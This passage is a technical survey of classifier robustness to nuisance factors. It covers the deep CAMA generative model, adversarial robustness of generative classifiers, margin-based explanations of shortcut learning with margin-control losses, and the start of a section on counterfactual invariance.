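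### How deep CAMA works

Zhang and colleagues built a generative classifier on this graph and called it deep CAMA, short for "causal manipulation augmented model". It factorises the joint distribution as

$$p(x, y, z, m) = p(m)\, p(z)\, p(y)\, p(x \mid y, z, m)$$

Here $z$ and $m$ are unlabeled vectors, which for digits contain 64 and 32 numbers respectively. Separate networks turn $y$, $z$ and $m$ into features, and another network merges these into an image. The design is a variational autoencoder, which pairs a generator with an inference network that estimates the hidden variables from the image.

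For clean training images, such as centred digits, the developer sets $m$ to a null value, 0. The natural aim would then be to maximise the probability of the images and their labels, but that requires adding up the contributions of every possible $z$, which is not feasible. The inference network $q$ instead proposes values of $z$ that could plausibly have produced the image, and training maximises a lower bound:

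$$\log p(x, y \mid m = 0) \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log p(x \mid y, z, m = 0)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid x, y, m = 0)\,\|\,p(z)\big) + \log p(y)$$

The first term on the right is high when the generator can rebuild the image from the label and the proposed $z$. The second is a penalty that grows with the distance, measured by KL, between the distribution of proposals and the prior $p(z)$. The third depends only on how common the label is. If the training set also contains manipulated images, the model infers $m$ for those, and only the clean images need to be identified as clean.

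To classify a new image, deep CAMA samples a value of $m$ from $q(m \mid x)$. For each candidate label $y_c$ it then samples $K$ values of $z$ and computes a weight for each:

$$w_{ck} = \frac{p(x \mid y_c, z_{ck}, m)\; p(y_c)\; p(z_{ck})}{q(z_{ck} \mid x, y_c, m)}, \qquad p(y_c \mid x) \approx \frac{\sum_k w_{ck}}{\sum_{c'} \sum_k w_{c'k}}$$

This is Bayes' rule with sampling in place of an exact sum. Dividing by $q$ corrects for the inference network sampling some values of $z$ more often than the prior would.

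The inference network estimates $m$ from the image without using the candidate label. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this does not follow from their graph, in which $Y$ and $M$ are dependent given $X$. The simplification probably does little harm for shifted digits, because one can see where a digit is without knowing which digit it is. It would cause trouble with the sixes and nines, because when an image looks like a 9, $m$ should represent "upright" if the candidate label is 9 and "upside down" if it is 6, but deep CAMA uses the same sampled $m$ for both.

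The last component is fine-tuning at test time. The model receives manipulated test images without their labels and adjusts itself to make them more probable, using the bound

$$\log p(x) \;\geq\; \log \sum_{c} \exp\big(\mathrm{ELBO}(x, y_c)\big)$$

where $\mathrm{ELBO}(x, y_c)$ is the lower bound on $\log p(x, y_c)$, now with $m$ inferred instead of set to 0. Labelled training images stay in the objective alongside the new ones. Only two networks change: the one that turns $m$ into features and the one that infers $m$ from the image. The causal argument is what justifies this choice, since an intervention on $M$ should leave the contributions of the digit and the writing style as they were.

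Zhang and colleagues also justify the choice by saying that $p(x \mid y)$ is invariant. But in their graph, moving the digits changes $p(x \mid y)$, and only $p(x \mid y, z, m)$ stays fixed.

### Results on shifted digits

In the motivating experiment, training a network on digits shifted along one axis made it worse at handling shifts along the other. Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment with a wider network and saw a similar drop in performance. With a convolutional network, which is designed to handle shifts, adding vertical shifts to the training data hurt performance on horizontal shifts, but adding horizontal shifts made little difference to performance on vertical ones. Discriminative training therefore does not always cause this kind of interference.

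When trained on centred digits and tested on vertically shifted ones, deep CAMA did only slightly better than an ordinary network. Two discriminative models with hidden variables also came close to it. Zhang and colleagues explicitly do not claim that generative models are more robust without fine-tuning, only that they are competitive.

Fine-tuning on unlabelled test images with the same shift clearly improved robustness. The default was half of the shifted test images, but 1% of them, about 100 images, was enough. Fine-tuning on vertical shifts did not reduce accuracy on horizontal ones, and fine-tuning on both kinds of shift also improved robustness.

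The formula for clean training shows why the model needs fine-tuning. Because $m$ is always 0, the generator is never trained on images with any other value of $m$, and $q(m \mid x)$ does not appear in the bound. The causal graph includes a mechanism by which position affects the image, but centred digits contain no information about how it works. Deep CAMA can represent this mechanism, which is useful, but it has to learn it from shifted images.

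When Zhang and colleagues included shifted images in training, the model learned to separate the shift from the digit. Given a shifted digit and $m = 0$, it redrew the digit at the centre and preserved its identity. Training on shifts along one axis improved accuracy on that axis without making the model less robust to shifts along the other, and fine-tuning then helped further. This is better evidence for the design than the results from clean training, because the ordinary network was also trained on shifted digits but became worse on the other axis.

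The comparison after fine-tuning is less fair, because Deep CAMA had access to unlabelled images with the same shift as the test images and the ordinary network did not. A discriminative network can also adapt to unlabelled inputs, for example through self-training. Adapting both models to the same images would show how much of the gain comes from the causal design and how much from the extra data.

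All of these experiments test how well classifiers handle unseen nuisance values, which Ye and colleagues call diversity shift, and not whether they rely on a learned correlation.

### Measurement data and wrong causal graphs

Zhang and colleagues also extended deep CAMA to tables of measurements, where the inputs can include causes of the label as well as effects. Let $A$ be the measured causes of $Y$, $X$ its effects, and $C$ other measured causes of $X$. Bayes' rule then gives

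$$p(y \mid a, x, c) = \frac{p(y \mid a)\, p(x \mid y, c)}{\sum_{k} p(k \mid a)\, p(x \mid k, c)}$$

They generated 1,000 artificial examples from a known graph with five classes and used 450 for training, 50 for validation and 500 for testing. In one test they shifted $C$ and let $X$ change accordingly. As the shift grew, accuracy fell drastically for an ordinary network, which received $A$, $C$ and $X$ as a single list without distinguishing their roles, but changed little for deep CAMA. In another test they shifted $X$ directly, as might happen when patients use a pain scale differently. Deep CAMA was more robust even without fine-tuning, and fine-tuning helped further.

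Zhang and colleagues use the formula to explain why generative models are robust to changes in $C$. But the formula does not contain $p(c)$, so the correct discriminative rule does not depend on the distribution of $C$ either. A discriminative network that learned $p(y \mid a, x, c)$ accurately for all values of $C$ would be just as robust. The ordinary network must have failed because it learned the rule badly where it had few or no examples, which is unsurprising with a training set of 450.

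The experiment therefore supports a claim about extrapolation, similar to the one Kilbertus and colleagues made about forward models. The artificial data suit this claim because simple quadratic functions generated the effects.

This part of the work depends heavily on a causal graph that someone has to supply. To test the effect of a wrong graph, Zhang and colleagues deliberately misclassified some effects of $Y$ as members of $C$. Accuracy fell, but deep CAMA remained more robust than the ordinary network as long as the errors were not too severe. In a harsher test, they swapped effects with members of $C$. Swapping one pair did little damage, but swapping several made the model much less robust.

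The graph matters less in the image experiments. The meta-reviewer of Zhang and colleagues' NeurIPS 2020 paper called the causal aspect "somewhat decorative" and said that essentially all the causal notions could be removed. This criticism has some merit. Mathematically, deep CAMA for images is an ordinary generative model with two sets of hidden variables, $m$ and $z$, which differ mainly in that developers set $m$ to 0 for clean images. The causal reading gives a reason to fine-tune only the parts tied to $m$, but someone could have arrived at the same procedure by thinking of $m$ as "whatever is new in the test data". With measurement data, by contrast, the graph determines which variables the model generates from which others, and a wrong graph makes the model worse.

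### Adversarial examples and earlier generative classifiers

Deep CAMA grew out of research on adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately altered in small ways to make a classifier fail. Several groups had suggested that generative classifiers would resist such changes. They argued that a small change may push a picture of a cat across a discriminative network's decision boundary, but a good generative model of dogs should still assign the picture a low probability.

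In *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) trained one variational autoencoder per digit. To classify an image, their system searches each autoencoder's hidden variables for the values that best reproduce the image, then compares the ten results. This is close to the search over causes that Kilbertus and colleagues recommended. The table gives the system's accuracy on MNIST when an attacker may alter each image up to a limit. Adversarial training means training a network on altered images, here with each pixel changed by at most 0.3 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white).

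| Limit on the change | Ordinary network | Adversarial training | Generative classifier | Generative classifier, pixels rounded to black or white |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 99.1% | 98.8% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| Overall size of 1.5 (Euclidean distance) | 8% | 35% | 80% | 39% |
| 0.3 per pixel | 0% | 88% | 8% | 77% |
| 12 pixels, by any amount | 19% | 0% | 78% | 82% |

The generative classifier was much more robust than the ordinary network to two of the three kinds of change. The adversarially trained network did well mainly on the kind it had been trained on. Rounding the pixels greatly improved the generative classifier's result on the per-pixel test, but an ordinary network with rounded pixels also reached 64% there, so most of that improvement need not have come from the generative model. When the generative classifier failed, the altered digits often looked ambiguous to people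 too, which suggests it was using the shape of the digit. Schott and colleagues warned that their approach did not scale well. It needs 8,000 random starting points and 50 optimisation steps per class for each image, and a preliminary version reached only 54% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes.

Li, Bradshaw and Sharma (2018), in *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?*, compared four generative and three discriminative models, all with hidden variables. The generative models were generally more robust, both on MNIST and on telling aeroplanes from frogs in CIFAR-10 photographs. On the photographs, under one standard attack, the best generative model kept 83.9% accuracy and the other three kept 67% to 68%. In the best model, a hidden variable causes both the label and the image, rather than the label causing the image. If robustness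 came from following the true direction of causation, as the causal argument holds, and the label really does cause the image, this model should not have come first.

Li, Bradshaw and Sharma said they were not claiming robustness against every possible attack. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-examined thirteen published defences, including the one by Li and colleagues, and found all of them substantially less robust than their papers had reported. This makes it hard to know what to conclude from the ranking of the four generative models.

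Zhang and colleagues tested deep CAMA on MNIST with two standard attacks. It was significantly more robust than an ordinary network, and fine-tuning on the altered images raised accuracy on them by another 20 to 40 percentage points without lowering accuracy on clean ones. On photographs of aeroplanes and frogs, deep CAMA was again more robust, and fine-tuning usually added 5 to 8 points. However, its accuracy on unaltered photographs was 88.85%, compared with 95.60% for a discriminative network.

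These results should count for less than the ones on shifted digits. Deep CAMA was not among the thirteen defences, but nearly all of those had already survived attacks adapted to them, which is a harder test than the two standard attacks used on deep CAMA. Adversarial changes also fall outside the paper's theory. An attacker computes them from the correct label and the classifier under attack, so they are not interventions on a factor independent of $Y$, and they may change the true label. Zhang and colleagues say their design excludes such attacks and that they would like to extend it to cover them.

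### Why success on digits did not carry over to photographs

Zhang and colleagues note that classifiers built from variational autoencoders score below 50% on the full CIFAR-10 task, even on unaltered images. Zhao, Pisu and colleagues (2024) tested deep CAMA itself in *A Robust Adversarial Ensemble with Causal (Feature Interaction) Interpretations for Image Classification* and found accuracy below 50% on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. Random guessing would give 10% on CIFAR-10, so the model had learned something, but few people would accept such low accuracy in exchange for robustness.

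*Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models* (Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2019) offers an explanation of why generative models can classify poorly. A generative model is scored on how well it models the entire image, including nuisance factors. Encoding a small photograph takes thousands of bits, and knowing which of ten classes it belongs to saves at most $\log_2 10 \approx 3.3$ of them. A model can therefore ignore the label almost completely and still score nearly as well as one that uses it properly. The paper's generative classifier reached only 56.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Adding a term that directly rewarded correct classification raised this to 83.2%, so the model became a reasonable classifier only when its training was partly discriminative.

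The next test used blends of two images from different classes. A good model should assign a low probability to a half-and-half mixture of a cat and a lorry. The model usually did this for blends on MNIST, where every blend between the two images passed as real for only 0.5% of pairs, compared with all pairs on CIFAR-10. An attack aimed at both the classifier and its detector for unusual images never succeeded on MNIST and always succeeded on CIFAR-10.

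Fetaya and colleagues replaced the black backgrounds of MNIST digits with greyscale photographs from CIFAR-10 to test whether the difficulty lay in recognising the objects or in modelling everything else. The digits were as easy to recognise as before, and accuracy was still 98% with the classification term included. But the model now treated blends of two images as it had on CIFAR-10. Blurring the backgrounds made the images easier to model again. The backgrounds were random, so they gave no information about the digit, and their complexity alone was enough to cause the problem. Most of what a generative network has to model in such images is the irrelevant background, which a discriminative network can ignore.

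Fetaya and colleagues also proved that a nearly perfect generative model can be easy to attack. They constructed a case in which the model's distribution is as close to the true one as desired, yet an attacker can slightly alter almost half of all inputs so that the model misclassifies them confidently and doesn't detect them as unusual. The construction works because nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies close to its surface, so a small region of error can be within a short distance of a large share of the data. The result rules out a general guarantee that nearly perfect generative models are robust, though a particular model may still be.

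Later researchers kept the idea but changed the components. Zhao and colleagues gave deep CAMA's generative part features from a pre-trained discriminative network as well as the image. This made it far more accurate on CIFAR-10, but the discriminative network does much of the recognition, so the hybrid is not good evidence that discriminative training caused the original problem. In *CausalDiff*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) replaced the autoencoder with a diffusion model, a stronger kind of image generator, and reversed a causal arrow, treating the essential content of the image as a cause of the label.

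### When the nuisance factor goes with the label

Deep CAMA assumes that $M$ and $Y$ are independent, as position and digit are in the shift experiments. In the Waterbirds training set, $M$ and $Y$ are strongly dependent. Zhang and colleagues allow for such dependence in the training data, where the label may cause $M$ or a confounder may influence both. They argue that a valid perturbation is an intervention on $M$, which removes every arrow into $M$ and so makes $M$ and $Y$ independent in the manipulated data.

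That is correct for the test data, but the model still has to learn $p(x \mid y, z, m)$ from training data that contains the dependence. Suppose a developer treated the Waterbirds training images as clean and set $m$ to 0 for all of them. The model would then have to model the backgrounds using only the label and $z$, and it could learn to associate water with waterbirds like any other generative classifier fitted to these images.

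Letting the model infer $m$ for every image would not necessarily fix this, because the generator receives both $y$ and $m$ and could still use $y$ to predict the background. To separate the class from the background, the model would have to learn from the 240 images that break the pattern, or a developer would have to label the backgrounds. It is a separate question whether even a perfectly trained classifier should ignore the background in such data. Zhang and colleagues leave class-dependent and time-varying manipulations to future work, and they do not claim to have solved the problem for large real-world applications.

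## The view that the training procedure is at fault

In Waterbirds, the kind of bird fixes the label. Someone who can see that the bird is a gull learns nothing more from the water behind it, however strongly water and waterbirds correlate. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, call problems like this perception tasks. If $s(x)$ is a core feature that determines the label, then

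$$p_{\text{train}}(y \mid x) = p(y \mid s(x)) = p_{\text{test}}(y \mid x)$$

The ideal discriminative classifier for the training data therefore ignores the background, and it would do equally well on the test data. This differs from the upside-down sixes and nines, where the correct $p(y \mid x)$ changed from one batch to the next. In a perception task the training target is correct, but networks still rely on the shortcut. Puli and colleagues blame the training procedure, which is usually gradient descent on cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification.

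### Margins and the direction of gradient descent

Suppose that there are two classes, with labels $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, and that the sign of the model's output $f(x)$ is its prediction. The margin on an example is $y f(x)$. It is positive if the prediction is right, and it grows with the model's confidence. Cross-entropy depends only on the margin:

$$\ell = \log\left(1 + e^{-y f(x)}\right)$$

This loss falls as the margin grows but never reaches zero. A linear model that already classifies every training example correctly can still lower its loss by making all its weights larger, so gradient descent keeps enlarging them. The predictions then depend on the direction in which the weights grow.

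With three training examples, one direction for the weights might give margins of 1, 1 and 1, and another might give 0.5, 5 and 5. At this scale, the uneven margins give the lower total loss, 0.49 against 0.94. If the weights become ten times larger, the even margins give a total loss of 0.00014 and the uneven ones 0.0067, nearly all of it from the example with the smallest margin. When the weights are large, the direction with the largest minimum margin has the lowest loss.

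Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that gradient descent on cross-entropy converges to this direction when the model is linear and some linear rule classifies all the training data correctly. The result is called the maximum-margin solution, and it solves

$$\min_w \|w\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_i\, w^\top x_i \geq 1 \ \text{ for every training example } i$$

The maximum-margin solution is the set of weights with the smallest norm that gives every example a margin of at least 1. As *Position: Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research* (2026) recounts, Lyu and Li extended the result in 2020 to homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the weights by a factor multiplies the output by a power of that factor. They also found that margins kept growing in networks that already fitted MNIST and CIFAR perfectly. The theory is less specific for homogeneous networks, because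 their version of the problem can have several solutions.

Giving rare examples more weight in the loss therefore does not help a linear model in the long run. This changes how much each error adds to the loss, but every example must still reach a margin of 1, so the solution is the same. Removing common examples does change the solution, but it also shrinks the training set.

### A shortcut that beats a perfect feature

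Puli and colleagues study a simple artificial task. The label $y$ is 1 or −1 with equal probability. The shortcut $z$ equals $y$ with probability $\rho$ and $-y$ otherwise. The input is

$$x = [\,B z,\; y,\; \delta\,]$$

where $\delta$ consists of independent Gaussian noise with variance 1. The second entry is a perfect core feature, since it is the label itself. The factor $B$ makes the shortcut large. With $B = 10$, a weight of 0.1 on the shortcut contributes as much to the output as a weight of 1 on the core feature, and gradient descent also picks up the shortcut faster.

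They trained a linear model on 1,000 examples with 300 input dimensions, $B = 10$ and $\rho = 0.9$, and tested it on data with $\rho = 0.1$, where the shortcut usually points to the wrong label. The model reached 100% accuracy in training, with a loss of about $10^{-9}$. Its test accuracy was under 40% even after 50,000 epochs (passes through the training data).

The model was right on about 90% of new examples where the shortcut matched the label, but on about 30% of new exceptions, where the shortcut contradicted the label. Yet it had fitted every exception in the training set by using the noise. A two-layer network with 3,000 training examples and 100 dimensions behaved similarly, with test accuracy below 40% after 40,000 epochs.

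Ordinary regularisation did not solve the problem. Puli and colleagues penalised large weights in an 800-dimensional version of the experiment, and the best setting brought test accuracy to about 50%. Stronger penalties lowered accuracy because they favoured the large-scale feature, which can affect the output with a small weight.

### Why memorising the exceptions can be cheaper

An approximate calculation shows why the maximum-margin solution can rely mainly on the shortcut. Suppose $B = 10$, with 2,000 training examples, 10 exceptions and 1,000 noise dimensions.

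A model that uses only the core feature needs a weight of 1 to give every example a margin of 1, so its squared norm $\|w\|^2$ is 1.

A model that uses the shortcut needs a weight of only 0.1, which adds 0.01 to the squared norm. This gives the ordinary examples a margin of 1 and the exceptions a margin of −1, so the noise has to add 2 to the margin of each exception. In 1,000 dimensions, each exception has its own almost unique noise vector $\delta_i$, with a squared length of about 1,000. The model can store the exceptions by setting its noise weights to

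$$w_{\text{noise}} = 0.002 \sum_{i \in \text{exceptions}} y_i\, \delta_i$$

Each exception then gains about $0.002 \times 1{,}000 = 2$. The squared norm of these weights is about $0.002^2 \times 10 \times 1{,}000 = 0.04$, so the total is 0.05, a twentieth of the cost of using the core feature alone. With $k$ exceptions and $d$ noise dimensions, the general estimate is

$$\|w\|^2 \approx \frac{4k}{d} + \frac{1}{B^2}$$

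This calculation ignores chance overlaps between noise vectors, which make storing one exception slightly change the margins of other examples. A rough allowance for them raises the total from 0.05 to about 0.14. Comparing the total with 1 also favors the shortcut too much, because a model that relies mainly on the core feature could use the other inputs as well. The method in Puli and colleagues' proof gives a lower bound of about 0.22 for all such models in this example. The shortcut's total is still below that bound, even though the model has only about half as many weights as training examples.

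Theorem 1 in their paper makes the argument general. It says that the shortcut contributes more than the core feature to the output of the maximum-margin classifier, with probability at least $1 - 1/(3n)$, under four conditions:

- the number $n$ of training examples exceeds some constant;
- fewer than a tenth of them are exceptions;
- the number of dimensions is at least a constant times $k \log(3n)$, so that there is room to memorise the exceptions;
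- $B$ is greater than a constant times $\sqrt{d/k}$, so that the shortcut is cheap to use.

Accuracy on new exceptions is therefore at most 50%. A corollary shows that the result holds even without overparameterisation (having more parameters than training examples), which earlier theories had treated as a main cause. Few people would expect ordinary logistic regression to fail this way when one input is a perfect predictor.

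However, the proof has very large constants, including one in the millions that multiplies $k \log(3n)$. Without overparameterisation, the theorem would apply to a dataset with a single exception only if the dataset had more than 100 million examples. Proofs of this kind often have loose constants, and the calculation above suggests that the effect occurs at much smaller sizes, but the theorem does not formally apply to that calculation or to the paper's own experiment.

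The experiment also fits the maximum-margin explanation less well than it first appears to. With about 100 exceptions and 300 dimensions, the estimated squared weight norm for the shortcut strategy is $4 \times 100/300 + 0.01 \approx 1.34$, more than the 1 needed to use the core feature. Overlaps would raise this further, and the mixture of the two strategies with the smallest norm still relies more on the core feature. The trained model may have been far from the maximum-margin solution. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026), which applies the same theory to methods for removing shortcuts, notes that gradient descent approaches that solution only at a rate of $1/\log t$ after $t$ steps. At that rate, going from a thousand steps to a million only halves the remaining gap, so the model's early reliance on the shortcut could last through any realistic amount of training. In a variant with 200 dimensions,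 Puli and colleagues' model gave the shortcut some weight but still classified all the test examples correctly.

So the experiment is good evidence that gradient descent on cross-entropy can miss a perfect feature, but weaker evidence that the preference for large margins is the reason.

### Training for uniform margins

A perfect core feature can give every example the same margin. A shortcut raises the margin on ordinary examples and lowers it on exceptions, so a classifier that uses the shortcut can equalize the margins only by also using the noise. By Theorem 2, if there are fewer dimensions than training examples and a linear classifier has exactly the same positive margin on every training example, then with probability 1 it uses only the core feature. Equal margins impose one equation per example, and there are more equations than weights, so a classifier that relies on random noise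 cannot satisfy them all.

Puli and colleagues turned this into four loss functions, which they call margin control. Each loss falls as the margin grows up to some point, then rises. One of them, spectral decoupling, comes from earlier work by Pezeshki and colleagues (2021) and adds a penalty on large outputs:

$$\ell_{\text{SD}} = \log\left(1 + e^{-y f(x)}\right) + \lambda\, |f(x)|^2$$

Marg-log uses a gentler penalty, $\lambda \log(1 + |f(x)|^2)$. The σ-stitch loss follows cross-entropy up to a chosen margin, then mirrors it so that the loss rises again beyond that point. The σ-damp loss shrinks large outputs before computing cross-entropy. On the artificial linear task, the four losses brought test accuracy to 100% or close to it, three of them within 5,000 epochs. Ordinary training was still below chance after 100,000 epochs.

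Puli and colleagues tested margin control on real data by fine-tuning a ResNet50 on images and BERT, a language model, on comments. They compared it with ERM and with two methods that first train an ordinary model to find likely exceptions. Just Train Twice then gives those exceptions more weight in a second round of training. Correct-n-Contrast trains a second model to represent examples of the same class similarly, whether or not their shortcuts match. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent. In each cell, the first number is for settings chosen using validation examples labelled by group, and the second is for settings chosen using class labels only.

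| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 72.8 / 57.5 | 70.8 / 69.1 | 60.1 / 60.7 |
| Just Train Twice | 75.2 / 53.3 | 71.7 / 71.7 | 69.9 / 53.4 |
| Correct-n-Contrast | 81.1 / 67.8 | 68.0 / 60.0 | 68.8 / 61.4 |
| Spectral decoupling | 81.4 / 70.3 | 80.5 / 78.7 | 69.9 / 67.8 |
| Marg-log | 82.8 / 74.2 | 78.2 / 77.9 | 68.4 / 66.8 |
| σ-damp | 79.4 / 70.8 | 78.6 / 74.8 | 69.6 / 65.6 |
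| σ-stitch | 81.1 / 76.7 | 75.9 / 74.5 | 67.8 / 66.0 |

All four margin-control losses beat ERM on every dataset. Their advantage over the two-stage methods is clearest without group labels. This is the more realistic case, since developers often do not know what the shortcuts are. Changing only the loss therefore reduces shortcut use in a discriminative classifier, without a model of the input or a causal graph.

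Uniform margins may not account for the whole gain. Each number is an average of only two runs, and on CelebA the ERM runs had a standard deviation of 9.4 points. The margin-control losses also had extra settings to tune, including a separate target or scale for each class to handle label imbalance. These per-class settings could have helped the rarer class, which often contains the worst group. Theorem 2 does not apply to these networks, because they are overparameterised and so many solutions have uniform margins, including some that memorise.

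ERM's results depend heavily on the learning rate (the size of each training step) and weight decay (a penalty on large weights). Only two of the eight combinations tested gave more than 60% accuracy on CelebA's worst group, while every margin-control loss exceeded 70% with all eight. Puli and colleagues suggest that high values of both settings make training unstable enough to stop margins from growing, and that well-tuned ERM therefore acts like margin control. In their best ERM run, the loss was about 0.4 on both ordinary examples and exceptions.

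Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, confirmed that large learning rates reduce reliance on shortcuts across many datasets, network designs and optimisers. They explain the effect differently, stressing the role of confident mistakes during training on examples where the shortcut fails. Their findings support the view that training details matter, but don't settle whether margins are the reason.

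### Overparameterisation and simplicity bias

The margin account developed from two older explanations. In 2020, Sagawa, Raghunathan, Koh and Liang showed that overparameterisation can make shortcut use worse when developers give minority groups more weight in the loss, because a large network can memorise those groups whatever their weight. But in their theoretical model, the shortcut carries information about the label that the core feature lacks, so even an ideal classifier would use it. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2021) considered core features that predict the label perfectly, and described properties of the data that lead a maximum-margin classifier to put some weight on the shortcut. However, their linear models were overparameterised, and the 200-dimensional experiment shows that a classifier can put some weight on the shortcut without making any errors.

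The other explanation is simplicity bias, the tendency of networks to learn simple patterns first. Shah and colleagues proved in 2020 that, in certain settings, a network learns a linear pattern before a non-linear one. A background may well be simpler than the shape of a bird. Puli and colleagues object that this describes only early training and does not explain why the network doesn't come to rely on the better feature later. Simplicity bias also cannot explain the result on their artificial task, in which the shortcut and the core feature are equally simple.

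A bias towards simple solutions may still matter in real networks, and the choice of optimiser affects it. *The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compares stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from a small batch of examples, with Adam, which also adjusts the step size for each weight. It proves that, in a simple two-layer network, gradient descent learns a straight decision boundary where the best one is bent, while a simplified form of Adam learns a bent one. Networks trained with Adam also had better worst-group accuracy than those trained with SGD on Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments.

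This complicates the margin account, because there is evidence that in linear problems Adam tends towards a different maximum-margin solution, which minimises the largest single weight instead of the squared norm. The shortcut would still score lower on that measure in the worked example, since its largest weight is about 0.1 and the core feature needs a weight of 1. But Theorem 1 does not cover this case, and Puli and colleagues used Adam or a variant of it for their image and text experiments.

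### Memorisation without large margins

Later work supports the role of memorisation more than that of margins. *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) analyses a similar linear model with and without noise specific to each example. Either way, the model learns the shortcut first. Without the noise, it cannot memorise the exceptions to the shortcut, so it eventually learns the core feature and generalises well. With enough noise, it memorises the exceptions, the training loss approaches zero, and nothing pushes it to learn the core feature. The paper proves that the model then predicts from the shortcut on nearly all new examples.

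Real networks also seem to memorise exceptions. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) reports that some parts of a network strongly affect accuracy on minority groups but barely affect accuracy on the majority.

Bayat and colleagues designed a training method around this idea. They train two networks on different halves of the data and use each to predict labels for the half it has not seen, where memorising cannot help. They then train the final model, giving more weight to the examples that were predicted wrongly. Without group labels, the method reached a worst-group accuracy of 88.1% on Waterbirds and 89.9% on CelebA, against 66.4% and 54.3% for ERM. The best margin-control results without group labels were 78.7% and 76.7%. The two papers did not use identical procedures, but their ERM baselines were within about three points of each other, so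 targeting memorisation directly may work better than controlling margins.

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, dispute the margin explanation more directly. They proved for linear networks that, as the spectral decoupling penalty becomes very strong, the decision boundary approaches the one from squared loss. Squared loss penalises any distance from a target of 1 or −1, so it does not reward large margins, but it can still favour shortcuts.

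Their analysis treats the data as clusters, with large ones for ordinary examples and small ones for exceptions. If the cluster centres are at right angles and all at distance 1 from the origin, the model's weight on the direction of a cluster has the size

$$|w| = \frac{\pi}{v + \pi}$$

where $\pi$ is the cluster's share of the data and $v$ is the average variance within clusters. For clusters with 45% and 5% of the data and $v = 0.5$, the weights are 0.47 and 0.09. If $v$ were 0, both would be 1. The scatter within clusters is what makes the common examples dominate.

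Lim and colleagues' result does not contradict Theorem 2. In Puli and colleagues' artificial task, a linear rule can give every example the same margin, but this is impossible when the data form scattered clusters. Uniform margins are a good goal when the model can achieve them with the core feature, but a penalty on large outputs cannot guarantee that it will do so.

Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, help to explain the difference. They studied linear regression with squared loss, where the true value depends only on the core feature. Without regularisation, and with enough data, the model learns essentially no spurious correlation. Penalising large weights introduces one, and at the penalty that gives the best accuracy on the training distribution, a stronger penalty would increase reliance on the spurious feature. They also show that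 overparameterisation acts like additional regularisation. Both this kind of regularisation and the maximum-margin solution favour small weights, and therefore large-scale features, whether or not larger margins reduce the loss.

Batch size may also affect whether a network learns shortcuts. Li, Gai and Zhang argue in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) that gradient descent on the full dataset favours shortcuts, while SGD with small batches favours core features. On coloured MNIST digits, smaller batches reduced reliance on colour, while random noise in the images increased it. Their theory uses squared loss and makes the strong assumption that the network already contains separate parts for the shortcut and the core feature.

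### Tasks without a perfect core feature

Puli and colleagues assume that a core feature determines the label, which is only approximately true of real datasets. To check this in CelebA, they trained a model on a subset with groups of equal size, so that gender could not serve as a shortcut. Its worst-group accuracy was 89%, and many of its apparent errors were photographs of blond people labeled "not blond". In CivilComments, some comments are ambiguous even to human readers. Margin control still helped on both datasets, so it can tolerate some label noise, but the theorems do not explain why.

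The fault is harder still to diagnose when the input leaves real doubt about the label, as a blurred photograph or an early-stage tumour may. If the nuisance factor helps resolve that doubt in the training data, the ideal $p(y \mid x)$ also depends on it, so a better training procedure could learn the shortcut more accurately.

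## The view that causal structure decides which constraint to impose

A developer can add a constraint to training to keep a network from using a nuisance factor, even one that helps predict the training labels. The network stays an ordinary discriminative classifier. Veitch and colleagues argue that the right constraint depends on whether the input causes the label or the label causes the input, and that the wrong one can make the classifier worse.

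Veitch and colleagues aim for counterfactual invariance, $f(X(z)) = f(X(z'))$, which means that changing only the nuisance factor $Z$ would not change the prediction. Ordinary data cannot show whether a classifier has this property, because each review or photograph exists in only one version. Testers sometimes write a second version, for example by changing "Mexican" to "Indian" in a restaurant review, but this is hard to automate for something as diffuse as sentiment. Veitch and colleagues therefore look for consequences of counterfactual invariance that can be measured in existing data, provided the data include $Z$.

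### Two causal graphs

They divide the input $X$ into three parts according to what causes what. Nobody has to say which words or pixels belong to which part.

- $X_{\perp Z}$ is the part that $Z$ does not influence.
- $X_{\perp Y}$ is the part that $Z$ influences but that has no causal link to the label $Y$.
- $X_{Y \wedge Z}$ is the part that $Z$ influences and that also has a causal link to $Y$.

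In the causal graph, arrows run from $X_{\perp Z}$ and $X_{Y \wedge Z}$ into the label. Suppose the task is to predict whether readers will vote a product review helpful, and $Z$ is the review's sentiment. The topic might belong to $X_{\perp Z}$. An enthusiastic reviewer may write more, and readers may find the extra detail helpful, so detail belongs to $X_{Y \wedge Z}$. Cheerful adjectives that add no useful information belong to $X_{\perp Y}$.

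In the anticausal graph, the arrows run from the label to the input. If $Y$ is a film's star rating and $Z$ is its genre, both shape the text of the review. The name "Adam Sandler" would belong to $X_{Y \wedge Z}$ if Sandler's comedies tended to be good and his other films bad.

Both graphs also have a dashed line between $Y$ and $Z$, which represents an association due to confounding or selection. This association makes $X_{\perp Y}$ useful to a classifier for predicting $Y$. The cheerful adjectives do not increase votes, but they indicate the sentiment, which predicts votes if the type of product influences both.

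Veitch and colleagues prove that a predictor is counterfactually invariant if and only if it depends only on $X_{\perp Z}$, at least when $Z$ is discrete. The measurable consequences follow from how $X_{\perp Z}$ relates to $Y$ and $Z$ in each graph.

### Signatures in the data

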